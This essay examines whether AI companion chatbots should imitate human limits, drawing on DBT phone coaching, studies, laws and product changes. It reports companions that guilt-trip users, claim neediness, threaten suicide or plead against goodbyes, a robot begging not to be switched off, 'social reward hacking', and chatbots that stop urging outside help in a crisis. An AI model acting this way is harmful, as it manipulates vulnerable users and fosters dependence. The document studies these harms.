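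The calls have a narrow purpose. A client who feels the urge to cut herself in the evening is supposed to ring before she does it. The therapist briefly asks what has happened and which skills she has tried, then helps her choose another, such as holding her face in cold water or sitting with her flatmate. The call often ends within ten minutes. They wait until the next session to discuss why she felt that way. She may also ring after a difficult session to repair the relationship, so that she doesn't spend a week believing her therapist hates her.

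Linehan saw that such calls could reward the behaviour they were meant to prevent. If a client hurts herself and then gets a warm conversation with her therapist, she may be more likely to hurt herself next time she is lonely. DBT therefore has a 24-hour rule, under which a client who harms herself can't ring for coaching until a day has passed, although the therapist will still act if her life is in danger. Clients soon learn to ring before they harm themselves.

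DBT therapists must also observe their own limits. One may be happy to take calls until midnight, while a colleague with a new baby stops at eight. Linehan wanted therapists to say that these limits were their own, and not pretend they were for the client's good. If the calls start to wear a therapist out, she tells the client before resentment sets in, and they treat it as a problem to solve together. She can also stretch her limits during a bad week and return to them afterwards. This advice could have helped the student therapist in Coyne's paper, who kept adding sessions.

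A chatbot could copy most of what keeps these calls from becoming a habit by keeping conversations short, sticking to one skill and asking what the user has already tried. Applying the 24-hour rule would need great care, because a therapist can judge from a client's voice whether she is in danger, and a chatbot may misjudge it. But a chatbot has no personal limits, such as a need for sleep. A therapist's limits give a DBT client practice in dealing with someone who likes her and wants to help but isn't always available, and she will need that with friends.

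In 2015, Samantha Chalker and colleagues reported that clients with borderline personality disorder who rang their therapists more often were less likely to drop out and had fewer symptoms. Their therapists were also more satisfied, which suggests the calls weren't wearing them out. But these findings have the same weakness as the figures for Ash, because clients who are doing well with a therapist may be more willing to ring.

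One older trial, reported by Evans, Morgan and colleagues in 1999, did randomise access. Its 827 participants had been admitted to hospital after harming themselves, and half received a card that let them telephone an on-call psychiatrist at any hour for six months. Overall, the card made no clear difference to how many harmed themselves again. Among people who had also harmed themselves before that admission, those with a card were more likely to do so again. Among people admitted after harming themselves for the first time, those with a card were, if anything, less likely to do so again, though that could be chance.

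A difference between subgroups is a weak basis for firm conclusions, and calling a psychiatrist one has never met is quite different from talking to a companion that remembers last night's conversation. Still, this trial is about the closest anyone has come to testing round-the-clock access by itself. The offer may have suited some people and harmed others, which the average result alone would not have shown.

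The card trial counted repeated self-harm, not dependence on the psychiatrist. Naline Geurtzen and colleagues in the Netherlands published a questionnaire in 2018 that measures dependence on a therapist, including submissiveness, the need for contact and the feeling that no other help would be good enough. Researchers testing a therapy chatbot could adjust the wording slightly and give the questionnaire to users at the end of treatment and again after a month without the chatbot.

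## Should an AI imitate human limits?

A DBT therapist who stops taking calls at eight is protecting her own evening. A chatbot has no such need, so its makers would have to invent limits for it or impose some from outside. People who propose this can mean very different things. Some want a companion that acts tired, some want a daily cap on use, and others only want it to stop promising a user that their sister will come round. Evidence against one of these designs may not apply to the others.

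### Four designs at three in the morning

Suppose the woman who has quarrelled with her sister is writing to the chatbot for the fourth night running.

A chatbot with a simulated limit acts as if it had human needs. It might reply that it is worn out, has heard a lot about this quarrel and would like to sleep. Or it might say that it feels hurt because she only writes when she is upset. Neither is true, but they would probably affect her differently, since tiredness gives her a reason to stop for the night and hurt gives her a reason to stay and apologise.

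An imposed limit is a rule that the company states openly. For example, after half an hour, the company notifies a user that she has used up tonight's time, that the chat will reopen at seven, and whom to call if she is in danger. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar limit between people. A nanny may grow fond of the child she looks after, but her contract sets when her duties end.

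Under changed conduct, the woman has the same access to the chatbot, but it replies differently. It still answers at once, but it doesn't ask again how she feels. It points out that she has written about the quarrel four nights in a row, declines to guess again whether her sister will forgive her, and offers to help her write a message to send in the morning. It might also ask whether any of her friends know. The chatbot can spot this pattern only if it remembers the earlier conversations.

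A refusal can also be cruel. Earp and colleagues imagine a lonely, depressed person who tells a chatbot they have nobody to talk to. The chatbot changes the subject and recommends "other resources". That might be a sensible boundary for a maths tutor, but it would look like a fault in a mental health app. A companion that has encouraged someone to confide in it for months seems closer to the mental health app.

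With fading support, the user agrees in advance that the help will decrease over time. While she feels fine, the woman sets up a plan in which the chatbot will talk for as long as she likes for the first two weeks. After that, it will first ask what she has already tried, and after two months she will write only on Sundays. Therapists do something similar when they space out the last few sessions.

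*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* suggests a related idea, a companion that becomes more independent over time. One precedent is the Tamagotchi, a pocket-sized digital pet from the 1990s. Neglected Tamagotchis died, which upset the children who owned them, but some well-raised ones found a partner and left home. However, the makers decided when a Tamagotchi would leave, while the woman chose her own timetable.

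| Design | Can she still write to it tonight? | Does it claim feelings it lacks? |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated limit | Perhaps, if she coaxes it | Yes |
| Imposed limit | No | No |
| Changed conduct | Yes | No |
| Fading support | Yes, but less as the weeks pass | No |

### What limits could do for people

When a friend loses patience with someone, her reaction gives them feedback, whether she means it to or not. In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues worry about companions that stay warm even towards people who abuse them. Such a companion can still correct a mistake or refuse a dangerous request, but its user never learns from it that cruelty has consequences. Knox and colleagues suggest short timeouts after abusive exchanges.

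The woman hasn't abused anybody, though. She needs to hear that she keeps returning to the same problem without making progress, and a chatbot can tell her so without seeming fed up. The need for feedback is therefore at least as good a reason to change how the chatbot responds as it is to make it simulate fatigue.

Limits may also keep people's expectations of one another realistic. Earp and colleagues sort what partners do for each other into care, transaction, hierarchy and mating. Care means meeting somebody's needs without expecting direct repayment, as parents do for their children and good friends do for each other. A chatbot can seem better at care than any human, so users might come to expect the same of people, forgive them less when they fall short, or prefer the AI. Earp and colleagues suggest that users' expectations might stay closer to what is normal between people if an AI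 were occasionally unavailable or grumpy.

The most direct argument for imitating human limits is that people who get used to an AI's constant availability may come to expect it from other people. So far, there is little evidence for this. Earp and colleagues cite early research suggesting that people who deal with AI agents come to expect immediate help from human agents too, but someone who grows impatient with a helpline may still be patient with a friend. People also seem able to expect different things from different relationships, just as dog owners don't usually expect their spouses to greet them as excitedly as their dogs do.

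The preprint *Empathic AI Will Undermine Human Kindness* makes a further argument from the fact that asking someone for sympathy is often an imposition and often brings unwelcome advice. An AI that is always ready with compassion spares people both, so they may stop seeking empathy from one another and stop giving it. This fits Li's explanation of the UBC trial, that a chatbot gives people no chance to offer anything back. But limiting the AI helps only if the people it turns away go to somebody else, and at three in the morning the woman might just lie awake.

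Knox and colleagues also worry that AI companions may one day offer healthier relationships than people can, which might make human relationships seem inferior or needlessly hard work. This could be a reason to limit companions even if they made their users better off, because the aim would be to protect human relationships themselves. Knox and colleagues present their worries as hypotheses for others to test, and they looked for some of them in science fiction. Nautilus' *What's Wrong with Having an AI Friend?* (2025) quotes the psychologist Paul Bloom's view that companions can already "make for better company than many real people do". He takes this as a reason to consider what they could offer lonely people.

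One reason for valuing a friend's limits doesn't justify imitating them in an AI. A friend who answers the phone at three in the morning gives up sleep to do it, which shows that she cares. Earp and colleagues call such attention a "costly signal" and suggest that an AI's attention may feel less meaningful because it isn't scarce. Having a chatbot pretend to be sleepy wouldn't change that, because it would still give up nothing by replying.

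### Deception and scarcity

An obvious objection to simulated fatigue is that it deceives people. Earp and colleagues assume that present AI systems have no experiences, which they describe as the prevailing view. If that is right, a company whose chatbot claims to need sleep is telling an upset person something false to manage her behaviour.

Defenders could reply that the chatbot's tiredness is fiction, and that many users know it. That seems right for role play, where someone who asks for a story about a night nurse has little reason to complain when the nurse goes home at dawn. But the woman didn't ask for a character, and she may well be too tired and upset to remember that the chatbot's tiredness is invented.

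A chatbot's pretence of needing sleep might also be easy to defeat. A user could tell the chatbot that it has just slept for nine hours, and it might agree and carry on. Knox and colleagues warn that people who discover artificial constraints on a companion may feel pressure to free it, and might remove important safeguards in the process.

Pretending to be tired may even backfire by making the chatbot seem more human. *All Too Human?*, by Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues, warns that people may form emotional connections to human-like AI and rely on it too much. Heng and Zhang's survey suggests that this risk would be greatest for anxiously attached people who readily see human qualities in machines.

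The scarcity objection applies to usage caps as well as to pretence. A friend goes to sleep for her own sake, because she has work in the morning, and any lesson the woman learns from it is a side effect. An AI that copied the friend's hours would leave the woman with nobody to answer her but would not have the friend's reason for being away, much like an online library that closed at night because library buildings do.

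A limit can do good even when nothing is scarce. Parents ration sweets when the cupboard is full because sweets can harm children, and they would stop if sweets turned out to be harmless. Similarly, a company that limits a chatbot for its users' benefit should choose the limit that helps them most, and there is no particular reason to expect that limit to resemble a human's bedtime. Even Winnicott's "good enough" mother is a closer model for gradually reducing support than for closing at a fixed time.

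### People in crisis and people with nobody else

A nightly cap would matter most to people who are awake and frightened at three in the morning and to those with nobody else to write to, while making little difference to someone who chats for ten minutes after lunch. Earp and colleagues think that for isolated, shy or socially anxious people, the benefits of a companion could substantially outweigh the concerns. They also mention places with too few carers, and disasters in which thousands of people need support at once.

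*In praise of empathic AI*, by Inzlicht, Cameron, Bloom and colleagues, is a broader defence of AI that expresses empathy. They argue that AI can simulate empathy without the biases that affect people, and that this could improve human welfare, though they acknowledge "serious pitfalls". Human listeners favour some people over others, and they get tired. A nurse at the end of a double shift may have little sympathy left for the last patient. Earp and colleagues add that not every bias is a fault, since some people would find it odd if a close friend's empathy were impartial.

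In *The Anti-Anti Approach* (2024), Inzlicht explains that the article was meant less to praise AI than to answer its critics, above all the neuroscientist Anat Perry. The article's defence of simulated empathy doesn't settle how much of it a person should have, just as a painkiller that works very well can still need a maximum dose.

Caps may also hurt people who are already attached. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) describes people who grew used to a companion's attention and affection and could suffer when its behaviour changed. One wrote, "I feel like you're not listening, and I'm completely heartbroken." A sudden cap could also take support away from people who seek a lot of reassurance, and Haeffel and colleagues linked that combination to depressive symptoms. Reducing access gradually might lower the risk, but nobody seems to have tested this.

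A company could exempt emergencies from a cap, but its software would have to recognise them from text and would sometimes be wrong. Users would also learn that writing about suicide keeps the chat open, and DBT's 24-hour rule exists to avoid that kind of reward. Unlimited access isn't necessarily safe either. In the 1999 trial of a card for ringing a psychiatrist at any hour, people who had harmed themselves more than once did worse if they were given the card.

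### Whose choice is it?

Many adults would resent a company deciding when they should go to bed. People can spend every evening with dull friends or a novel without having to justify it. Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, in *The Code That Binds Us* (2024), think it would be hard to insist that people use AI to improve themselves, since they don't have to use their friends that way. They also point out that someone may want an AI precisely because it isn't human. Imitating human limits would remove the main attraction for that person.

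The usual reply is that people can want something and also want to stop wanting it. Knox and colleagues compare some companion design to handing a cigarette to a person who craves one but is trying to quit. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) quotes a blogger who fell for a chatbot that would "never ghost you or reply slower". He chatted for hours without breaks, and afterwards wrote that he had never expected to be "so easily emotionally hijacked". Nobody forced him to carry on, but he plainly didn't endorse what had happened to him.

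Alignment usually means getting an AI system to pursue the goals or values people want it to. Kirk and colleagues argue that researchers too often treat those goals as fixed, when a companion can change what its user wants. They use "socioaffective alignment" to mean aligning an AI with human goals while accounting for how the AI and its user influence each other. They use "social reward hacking" to mean that an AI, with or without intending to manipulate, uses social cues to shape what a user wants in a way that gets it longer conversations or better ratings but harms the user's long-term well-being.

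Suppose that in January the woman would rather ring a friend, but by April, after three months with an AI companion, she would rather write to the companion. If the company asks her then, she will truthfully say that she is getting what she wants. Her answer is weak evidence that the product is good for her, because the product helped form that preference. But people change one another's preferences too, and a new friend might also have made her less keen on the old one. Kirk and colleagues admit that it is hard to tell a legitimate change of preference from undue influence. A company that imposed limits would also be shaping its users' preferences.

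Agreeing on the limit beforehand avoids some of this. The woman who makes a plan on Sunday afternoon is limiting herself, with the company's help. Manzini and colleagues favour assistants that "scaffold" people's ability to run their own lives rather than make decisions for them. The difficulty comes at three in the morning, when she wants to cancel the plan. A plan she can cancel with one tap won't help on the nights it was meant for, but one she can't cancel at all may leave her without the companion on the worst night of the year. Letting her cancel from the next morning, with an exception for danger, might be a tolerable compromise, though the company would face the same problem of recognising danger.

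### Companions that say they need people

Some companions already imitate human needs, so there is evidence on the first design. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people from seven countries who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI between the ages of 18 and 25. Thirteen also shared parts of their chat logs. The participants used a wide range of chatbots, including Replika, Character.AI and ChatGPT.

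One man told his companion that he was tired of studying. It replied that this made it wonder whether he would stop talking to it when he was busy or his life improved. He immediately asked what was worrying it, so within two messages he had gone from sharing his own complaint to looking after the software.

A woman told her AI companion every morning that she loved him. He kept asking whether she really did, or was only there because he met some need of hers. "I kept swearing—but he just wouldn't believe me," she said. Coyne described this process in depression, and here the user is in the position of the worn-out relative. Real relatives eventually withdraw, but a user who believes that the companion suffers may feel that she can't.

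Companions' expressions of feeling also made it harder for users to leave. Another woman had decided to delete Replika once her exams were over, but the farewell conversation made her "second-guess everything". A Character.AI companion threatened to kill itself when its user tried to break up with it. The character came from a book and had a mental illness, so this was probably an extreme case. But the threat frightened the user, who said she was scared to try an AI relationship again.

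The closest example of a companion that withdraws is one woman's AI boyfriend, who angrily blocked her when they argued. Instead of turning to her friends, she worked to win him back, used up her free messages for the day, and then had to pay for more. A simulated limit like this can increase use, and a company could make money from it.

Chen and Hiniker had no comparison group, and some of their participants may have been unusually involved with their AI companions, since they had posted publicly about the relationships. The interviews show how a companion's needs can keep someone from leaving, but not how often this happens. Knox and colleagues cite an experiment that offers better evidence of cause. Researchers randomly assigned people to a small robot that begged not to be switched off or to one that did not object. More people left the robot on when it objected, and many of them said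 they felt sorry for it. Leaving a robot on is a far smaller matter than staying in a relationship, but people seem to feel the same pull in both cases.

None of this tests tiredness directly. A companion that yawned and said goodnight might persuade some people to go to bed. Users who believed it was tired might also feel guilty about keeping it awake, or ask in the morning whether it had slept. Knox and colleagues suggest giving companions a preference for "extended downtime", but they also tell designers to avoid expressions of vulnerability, fear or suffering. A companion could perhaps follow both pieces of advice by cheerfully saying it was leaving to do something else, but it would still be claiming a wish that it probably doesn't have.

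One possible benefit of simulated needs, according to Earp and colleagues, is that users might practise noticing and responding to someone else's feelings. Whether they learn anything useful depends on what they practise. Asking a companion about its day could be harmless practice, but declaring love every morning to one that refuses to believe it is poor preparation for any relationship.

### Which disagreements are about facts?

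Research could settle several of these disputes. Studies could track what people do when a chat closes at night. They might sleep, ring someone, lie awake or open a different chatbot, and a cap makes sense only if enough of them do something better than keep talking. Researchers could also test whether months with a patient AI make people less patient with their families, and whether more users start to look after a companion that says it is tired than one that gives the same advice plainly. Wang's experiment already gives some support for changing how the AI behaves, since people felt they needed the AI less after guidance than after reassurance.

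Trials wouldn't settle every disagreement. Someone who thinks lying to users is wrong would still object to an AI that pretends to yawn, even if a trial showed that the yawns improved users' sleep. Manzini and colleagues say that a relationship with an AI should meet minimum standards of benefit, human flourishing, autonomy and care. Autonomy includes consent, which requires people to know the relevant facts, so an AI that claims to have a headache fails that standard even if the lie works. A time limit that cuts off a person in distress could fail on care. Manzini and colleagues leave open whether to limit people's time at all, and whether any limit should depend on age. But they say developers shouldn't design an assistant to create emotional dependence, for example by having it claim to have missed its user.

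How much weight to give the future over the present is also partly a matter of values. Kirk and colleagues treat it as a dilemma between one person's present and later wishes. The woman who wants comfort at three in the morning may wish next spring that she had learned to settle by herself. Researchers can estimate how much tonight's comfort will harm her later, but how much of it she ought to give up is a value judgment. Kirk and colleagues describe "friction by design", putting small obstacles in the way of asking the AI so that people keep their own abilities. Whether that seems considerate or bossy will depend partly on whether the user asked for it.

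The deepest disagreement is over what human relationships are worth apart from how they make people feel. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (Cheong, 2026) argues that marriage makes each partner vulnerable to the other, and that a bond is a subscription if it lasts only as long as the user pays and the company allows it. A widower with an AI companion that is always available might be happier, calmer and healthier than he was with his friends, and no longer see any of them. Some people would call that a success, but others would think that he and his friends had lost something important, whatever he scored on a loneliness questionnaire.

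## Which limits have been tried, and do they work?

Governments and companies have begun limiting AI companions. They use mostly reminders for adults and reserve stricter limits for children.

### Reminders required by law

New York's companion law, in force since November 2025, covers users of every age. Under the New York State Senate's *§ 1702. Notifications* (2025), a company must tell users that they are not communicating with a human. It must do this at the start of a conversation (once a day is enough) and at least every three hours if the conversation continues. It doesn't have to suggest a break.

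The bill that created this rule, the New York Legislature's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), defines an AI companion narrowly, as a system that retains information from earlier conversations, asks unprompted questions about emotions, and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters. A companion with its memory switched off might therefore fall outside the law, though it would be just as available and patient. The bill also exempts systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help, so it is unclear whether the law covers ChatGPT, even though most people who seek emotional support from AI use general assistants.

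California's definition is broader. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, and exempts those used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. But it requires timed reminders only for users the company knows are minors. Companies must tell adults that the chatbot is not human only if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was. An earlier draft, described by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, required companies to remind all users and to take reasonable steps to stop companions from encouraging people to use them more, but the legislature dropped both requirements.

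China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a full translation by a Japanese law firm, sets out two reminders in separate sentences. If a company notices that a user is becoming too dependent, it must remind them prominently that the replies come from AI. Whenever a user continues for more than two hours without stopping, the company must remind them to watch the time. English summaries, including Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), apply the two-hour reminder only to users who seem dependent. The full translation's wording applies it to everyone. That rule is much easier to follow, because a company can measure two hours more reliably than dependence.

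| Law | Who must get the timed reminder | How often | What it must tell them |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 2025 | All users | At the start, then at least every 3 hours | They are not communicating with a human |
| California's SB 243, as passed in 2025 | Users known to be minors | At least every 3 hours | Take a break; the chatbot is not human |
| China, 2026 | All users, on the full translation | Every 2 hours of continuous use | Watch how long they are using it |

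Few conversations last long enough to trigger the later reminders, which come every three hours. The woman who writes about her sister for twenty minutes at three in the morning would never get one, even if she did it every night. The heaviest user in the trial by Fang and colleagues wouldn't get one on an average day either. In New York, someone who talks to an AI boyfriend for eight hours a day without pausing would get two after the opening reminder. Neither state defines a "continuing" interaction, so stopping for supper might restart the three-hour count.

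### Harder limits for children

California has already gone further with *Senate Bill No. 1119* (California Legislature, 2026), which is named after Adam Raine and was signed on 10 September 2026. It amends the section of the code that contains the three-hour reminder. Lecher reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026) that the law sets time limits on minors' use of chatbots. Companies must also alert a child's parents if their chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. OpenAI supported the bill.

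The law could affect adults too. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that companies must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors. An adult who doesn't want to prove her age to a companion app might therefore get the time limit for minors.

New York followed on 28 October with a law that bans 12 categories of "unsafe" chatbot features for minors from 1 January 2027. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that Governor Kathy Hochul said minors would no longer have access to chatbots that pretend to be their friends, boyfriends or girlfriends. The law would also stop chatbots from keeping sensitive information about a minor's health, which makes it one of the few laws to limit memory. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst, told LaCasse that the categories are so broad that it's unclear where "ordinary conversational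 responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". For example, the law might or might not allow a chatbot to ask a 15-year-old how her exam went.

Laws in Washington and Oregon also start on the same day, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*. MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation* reports that Washington will require hourly reminders for minors, and Oregon will require companies to stop chatbots from simulating romantic interest or emotional dependence with minors. Oregon's rule targets the chatbot neediness that made some of Chen and Hiniker's participants feel unable to leave.

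China bans virtual partners and virtual relatives for all minors. Children under 14 need a parent's consent to use other human-like services, and companies must offer a mode for minors that includes time limits.

### Caps, breaks and exits in the products

Character.AI made the most drastic product change, announcing in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s within a month. Until then, it limited them to two hours a day and planned to lower the limit as the date approached. This looks a little like fading support, but the company chose the timetable and the users hadn't agreed to it. Psychiatric Times' *Uses and Abuses of Chatbot Companionship* (2026) describes young people filling forums with panic and grief about "losing the only 'person' who listens".

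In August 2025, OpenAI added a gentler limit to ChatGPT. During long sessions, a pop-up asked whether it was a good time for a break, and the user could dismiss it with a tap. OpenAI said it would keep adjusting when the reminders appeared. According to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI updating ChatGPT to encourage healthier use*, the company also said that it measures success by whether users return, not by how long sessions last. That gives it less reason to prolong conversations, but a user who returns every night because she can't sleep without ChatGPT still counts as a success.

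Since September 2025, parents who link their ChatGPT account to a teenager's have been able to set quiet hours during which the teenager can't use ChatGPT. They can also turn off its memory separately. Quiet hours are about the closest any large company has come to making a chatbot unavailable for part of the day, as a sleeping friend would be, although parents choose the hours.

Anthropic gave some of its Claude models a version of another human limit, the freedom to leave. Since August 2025, they have been able to end a conversation if a user is persistently abusive or keeps asking for something harmful, and repeated attempts to change the subject have failed. The user can open a new chat immediately. Anthropic presented this partly as a precaution in case the models have welfare, and told them not to use it with anyone who might be about to hurt themselves or others. Users learn that the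 conversation is over, which is some of the feedback that Knox and colleagues wanted, but the feature doesn't limit polite users who come back every night.

### Written rules, and tests of whether models follow them

Developers also write guidelines for how their models should treat people who rely on them. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section on respecting people's real-world ties to its guidelines, the Model Spec. The section discouraged language that might isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant, even when they thought of it as a companion.

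Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, judges reliance by whether the person "would endorse" it "on reflection". Relying on Claude for code is fine for someone who doesn't want to learn programming. When Claude gives emotional support, it is supposed to encourage the person to have other support in their life too. The stated aim is for people to return to Claude as they would to a trusted friend, because it does them good, and not from compulsion. The standard is sensible but hard to apply at three in the morning, when someone is in no state to reflect and Claude has only their messages to go on.

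OpenAI tested its models on more than a thousand difficult conversations involving emotional reliance. In October 2025 it reported that an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 97% of them, up from 50% for the previous version, and said it would include emotional reliance in the standard safety tests for later models. But OpenAI wrote both the test and the definition of a good reply, and the score measures replies, not whether anyone became less dependent.

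In an outside test, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) examined how chatbots respond when a user in crisis refuses to talk to anybody else. For *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, they ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then turned down every suggestion of outside help, up to ten times, with lines such as "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you".

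All 17 chatbots recommended outside help at first, but they differed in how long they continued after the user refused. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending it through an average of 9.94 out of ten refusals, and Claude Opus 5.5 through 0.01, so it almost always stopped after the first. Chatbots that stopped sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's support. After one refusal, Claude Opus 5 replied, "I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." In all five cases where the researchers could compare two versions of a chatbot, the newer one stopped sooner.

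These numbers are not a sound basis for ranking the chatbots by safety. The Claude models asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply after a refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash hardly ever asked once the user had changed the subject. Repeating a hotline number ten times may not help the user, and only 2% of the 8,818 replies that urged the user to seek help elsewhere asked what was stopping the user from doing so. Nepal and colleagues also tested the models without the extra instructions and safety software that consumer apps may add. Still, a user who says she would rather talk to the chatbot than to a person is showing the reliance that the written rules are about, and many of the models went along with it.

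### Companions that resist a goodbye

Some companion apps discourage users from leaving instead of limiting their use. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and two colleagues collected 1,200 replies to users' goodbyes, 200 from each of six popular apps. They looked for tactics such as telling users it was too soon to go, making them feel guilty, hinting at something they would miss, or ignoring the goodbye. Some role-playing companions described grabbing the user's arm.

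| App | Share of replies that used such a tactic |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The score for Flourish, a wellness app, shows that a companion can let people leave. The researchers couldn't tell whether the other companies had deliberately trained their chatbots to discourage users from leaving. A language model trained on romantic fiction might plead with users to stay even if nobody designed it to.

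The researchers then tested the tactics in experiments with about 3,300 American adults in total. The most effective ones got people to send up to 14 times as many messages after saying goodbye as they did when the chatbot let them go. Since people normally send almost nothing after saying goodbye, this may mean only a few extra messages. People stayed out of curiosity or annoyance rather than enjoyment. In the last experiment, the more coercive tactics also made people more inclined to stop using the app, so a company that cares about return visits might do better without them.

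A companion that asks users to stay can undermine a time limit. A user might get a reminder after three hours, decide to stop and say goodnight, only for the companion to urge her to keep talking. China's rules require the company to stop the service promptly when a user, adult or child, asks to leave, and forbid it from obstructing the exit by continuing the conversation. However, the maximum fine for breaking the rules is about US$30,000, which a large company would barely notice.

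### Does it help to be told that it isn't human?

Alex Bores, a New York legislator, told Gothamist that people know they're talking to an AI but start to react as if it were human, and that interrupting them with a reminder can stop feelings from developing (*NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*). In Psychiatric Times, psychiatrist Allen Frances and his co-author also recommend regular reminders. Heng and Zhang's finding about people who readily see human qualities in things offers some indirect support.

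Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in 2026 that reminding users their companion isn't a person could do harm. Most users already know they're talking to software, and some confide in it because software won't judge them or gossip. Someone with no one else to talk to might feel more alone after hearing it again. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo based this argument on research on companion users, not on a trial of reminders.

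Yidan Yin and colleagues reported in 2024 that AI-written replies made people feel more heard than human-written ones did, but that the effect weakened when participants learned that an AI had written them. In nine studies by Matan Rubin and colleagues, 6,282 participants rated replies as more empathetic and supportive when they believed a human had written them. So reminding users that a companion is an AI may well take away some of the comfort, which is roughly the effect Bores hopes for and Laestadius and Campos-Castillo fear.

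I doubt the effect would be as large for established users. The people in those experiments were finding out who had written a message, whereas someone who installs Replika knows from the start. The participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues also knew they were talking to an AI, and their separation distress rose anyway. Most people probably stop reading the notice after they have seen it many times. So the risk that Laestadius and Campos-Castillo describe may be concentrated in a small number of very lonely users, and it could be easy to miss in an average across all users.

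### Pauses and time limits on phones

Social media companies have used break reminders and time limits for years, so there is better evidence on whether people heed them. In 2023, TikTok gave users under 18 a default limit of 60 minutes a day, after which they had to enter a passcode to continue. Internal documents that came out in a lawsuit by the state of Kentucky showed that when TikTok tested the tool, teenagers' average daily use fell from about 108.5 minutes to about 107.

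This is a bad sign for chatbot reminders, which require even less of the user than entering a passcode. The comparison is imperfect because a chat, unlike an endless video feed, has natural places to stop, which may make stopping easier. But it may be harder for a teenager who is in the middle of telling a chatbot about a break-up.

Interruptions seem to work better before people start using an app. David Grüning and colleagues studied an app called one sec, which makes people wait a few seconds when they open another app, such as Instagram, and then asks whether they still want to. Over six weeks, 280 users gave up on opening the other app 36% of the time. By the sixth week, they were trying to open it 37% less often than in the first. In a follow-up experiment, the option to cancel had the largest effect, and the delay also helped. A message asking people to think about their use made little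 difference, and the reminders required on chatbots are mainly messages too.

These people had installed one sec because they wanted to cut down, and much of the use it stopped was probably absent-minded. A pause of a few seconds might stop someone who checks in with a chatbot forty times a day, but it would probably do very little for the woman, who deliberately opens a companion at three in the morning because of a quarrel.

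Limits that people set for themselves have the strongest support. Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song ran a trial with about 2,000 American smartphone users, published in 2022 as *Digital Addiction*. Some got an app that let them set daily limits for their other apps, with any change taking effect the next day. They used their phones 22 minutes a day less than the comparison group, or about 16%, and the effect lasted for the twelve weeks of the trial. Nobody paid them to set a limit, so many evidently wanted help controlling their use.

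This is encouraging for the kind of plan the woman might make on a Sunday afternoon, especially as the next-day rule stopped people from cancelling a limit in a moment of temptation. The finding applies best to users who already feel they talk to a companion too much, because people who are happy with their use, or too dependent to consider a limit, won't set one.

A limit can reduce use without improving well-being. In a 2018 trial, Melissa Hunt and colleagues asked some of 143 American students to limit Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat to ten minutes each per day for three weeks. They became less lonely and less depressed than students who carried on as usual. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, two weeks without AI also reduced loneliness slightly. But both groups in Hunt's trial knew what they had been asked to do, and students on a campus have other people around. An isolated widower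 who limits his AI companion to ten minutes a day may just have less conversation, without becoming less lonely.

### Curfews and caps on games

China and South Korea have tried compulsory national limits. From 2019, China limited minors to 90 minutes of online gaming on most days and banned it between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. In 2021, it cut the allowance to one hour, from 8 to 9 p.m., and only on Fridays, Saturdays, Sundays and public holidays.

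The 2021 rule worked extremely well, according to the companies' figures. Tencent, China's largest games company, reported that minors accounted for 0.7% of the time spent on its games in China in September 2021, down from 6.4% a year before. But Tencent could count only the players it had identified as minors, so a boy's time on his grandmother's account would be counted as adult play.

David Zendle and colleagues tested the 2019 rule using data that didn't come from the companies it regulated. They analysed more than 7 billion hours of play from Chinese accounts, and defined heavy play as more than four hours a day, six days a week. Heavy play didn't fall after the rule came in; if anything, an account was 1.14 times as likely to show it in a given week. This suggests that the rule didn't reduce heavy play overall, but the data didn't include players' ages, so a rise among adults could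 hide a fall among children. The study also ended before the stricter rule of 2021.

South Korea's gaming curfew is the closest precedent for shutting off AI companions at night. From 2011 until the start of 2022, the law blocked under-16s from online computer games between midnight and 6 a.m. Changjun Lee and colleagues estimated that it gave teenagers about a minute and a half more sleep. Many teenagers weren't gaming at that hour anyway, and those who were could switch to phone games, which the law didn't cover, or use a parent's identity number.

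Chatbots would be harder to limit than games for at least two reasons. Many online games are less fun when friends can't play, so locking all children out at once makes the game less tempting for each of them. A shared lockout wouldn't have that effect with companions, because a companion is just as good when nobody else is using one. Also, a company can switch off a game without affecting anything else, but a teenager may need ChatGPT for homework at nine and confide in it at ten. To limit only the confiding, the software would have to recognise it.

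Users readily switched chatbots when China's new rules took effect. That day, Alibaba closed the companion feature in its chatbot Qianwen, and ByteDance gave users of Doubao until 15 October to transfer their data to a sister app. According to Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors*, several other chatbots then reported an influx of users from both and began asking for proof of identity. Nobody has counted how many people switched and how many stopped using a companion, but a company that limits its own companion can expect at least some users to move to a competitor's.
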